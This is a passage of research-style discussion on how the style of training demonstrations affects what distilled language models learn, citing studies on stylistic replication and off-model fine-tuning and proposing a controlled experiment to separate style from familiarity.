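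Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance: Distilled Language Models Reason via Stylistic Replication*, built reasoning traces that reproduced only the stylistic patterns of successful reasoning. Models trained on these traces performed about as well as models trained on real ones, even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers. But the patterns included the reasoning's structure as well as its wording, and the experiments with shuffled steps suggest that structure is closer to skill.

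Checking each step shows whether a model performs a move well. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) sorts the steps in medical reasoning by what they do, such as raising a possible diagnosis, ruling one out or correcting an earlier claim. After distillation, the student model chose the right final answer more often, but every kind of step became less reliable. Experts who rate a tutoring model should therefore judge whether each hint and question suits the pupil, as well as whether the lesson reaches the answer, 56.

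### When style affects how well content is learned

Style can also change how much a model learns from correct content. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) found that largely correct demonstrations in unusual styles lowered most student models' maths accuracy by roughly 6% to 12%, and that rewriting the demonstrations plainly removed the harm. If the expert's style is hard for a model to learn from, a model trained on expert content in that style could score worse than one trained on the same content in plain style.

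Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, proved that this can happen in a simplified model that chooses between two answers, each of which it can phrase in several ways. It gives each phrase a score and picks the highest. The margin in favour of "yes" is

$$D = m + \max_{\text{yes phrases}} s - \max_{\text{no phrases}} s$$

where m is how strongly the meaning of the prompt favours "yes", and s is the extra score that the model gives a phrase because of its style. Suppose a teacher almost always says "Absolutely!" for yes but varies the wording for no. After training on the teacher's replies, "Absolutely!" might get an extra 0.8 on some prompts, while no phrase for "no" gets more than 0.1. If m is −0.5, the correct answer is no, but D is −0.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the model says "Absolutely!" Every demonstration could have been correct. Reinforcement learning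 that rewarded only the meaning didn't cause this drift when the model started with no preference between phrases. The proof covers a very simple model and a limited amount of training, so it shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common in chatbots.

A small model may learn best from demonstrations in its own style. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that a stronger model's polished maths solutions were rated higher in quality than small models' own solutions but could teach those models less. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* suggests that a model reasons poorly in an unfamiliar style. For example, Qwen models stopped using their usual mathematical formatting after training on a Llama model's outputs.

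Some training methods already use this. *RAFT* (2026) has the model rewrite correct answers in its own style, then filters out rewrites that change the meaning. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a separate model for the rewriting and reports lower training loss from the start and less forgetting.

For the crossed experiment, the researcher can measure the base model's loss on each set before training. If the loss is much higher for the expert style than for the plain one, the sets also differ in how familiar they are to the model. A fifth set, with the expert's content in the base model's own style, would help to separate the effects of familiarity and style. If a model trained on that set scored highest on knowledge and lowest on style match, imitating the expert's voice would have made the expert's knowledge harder to learn.
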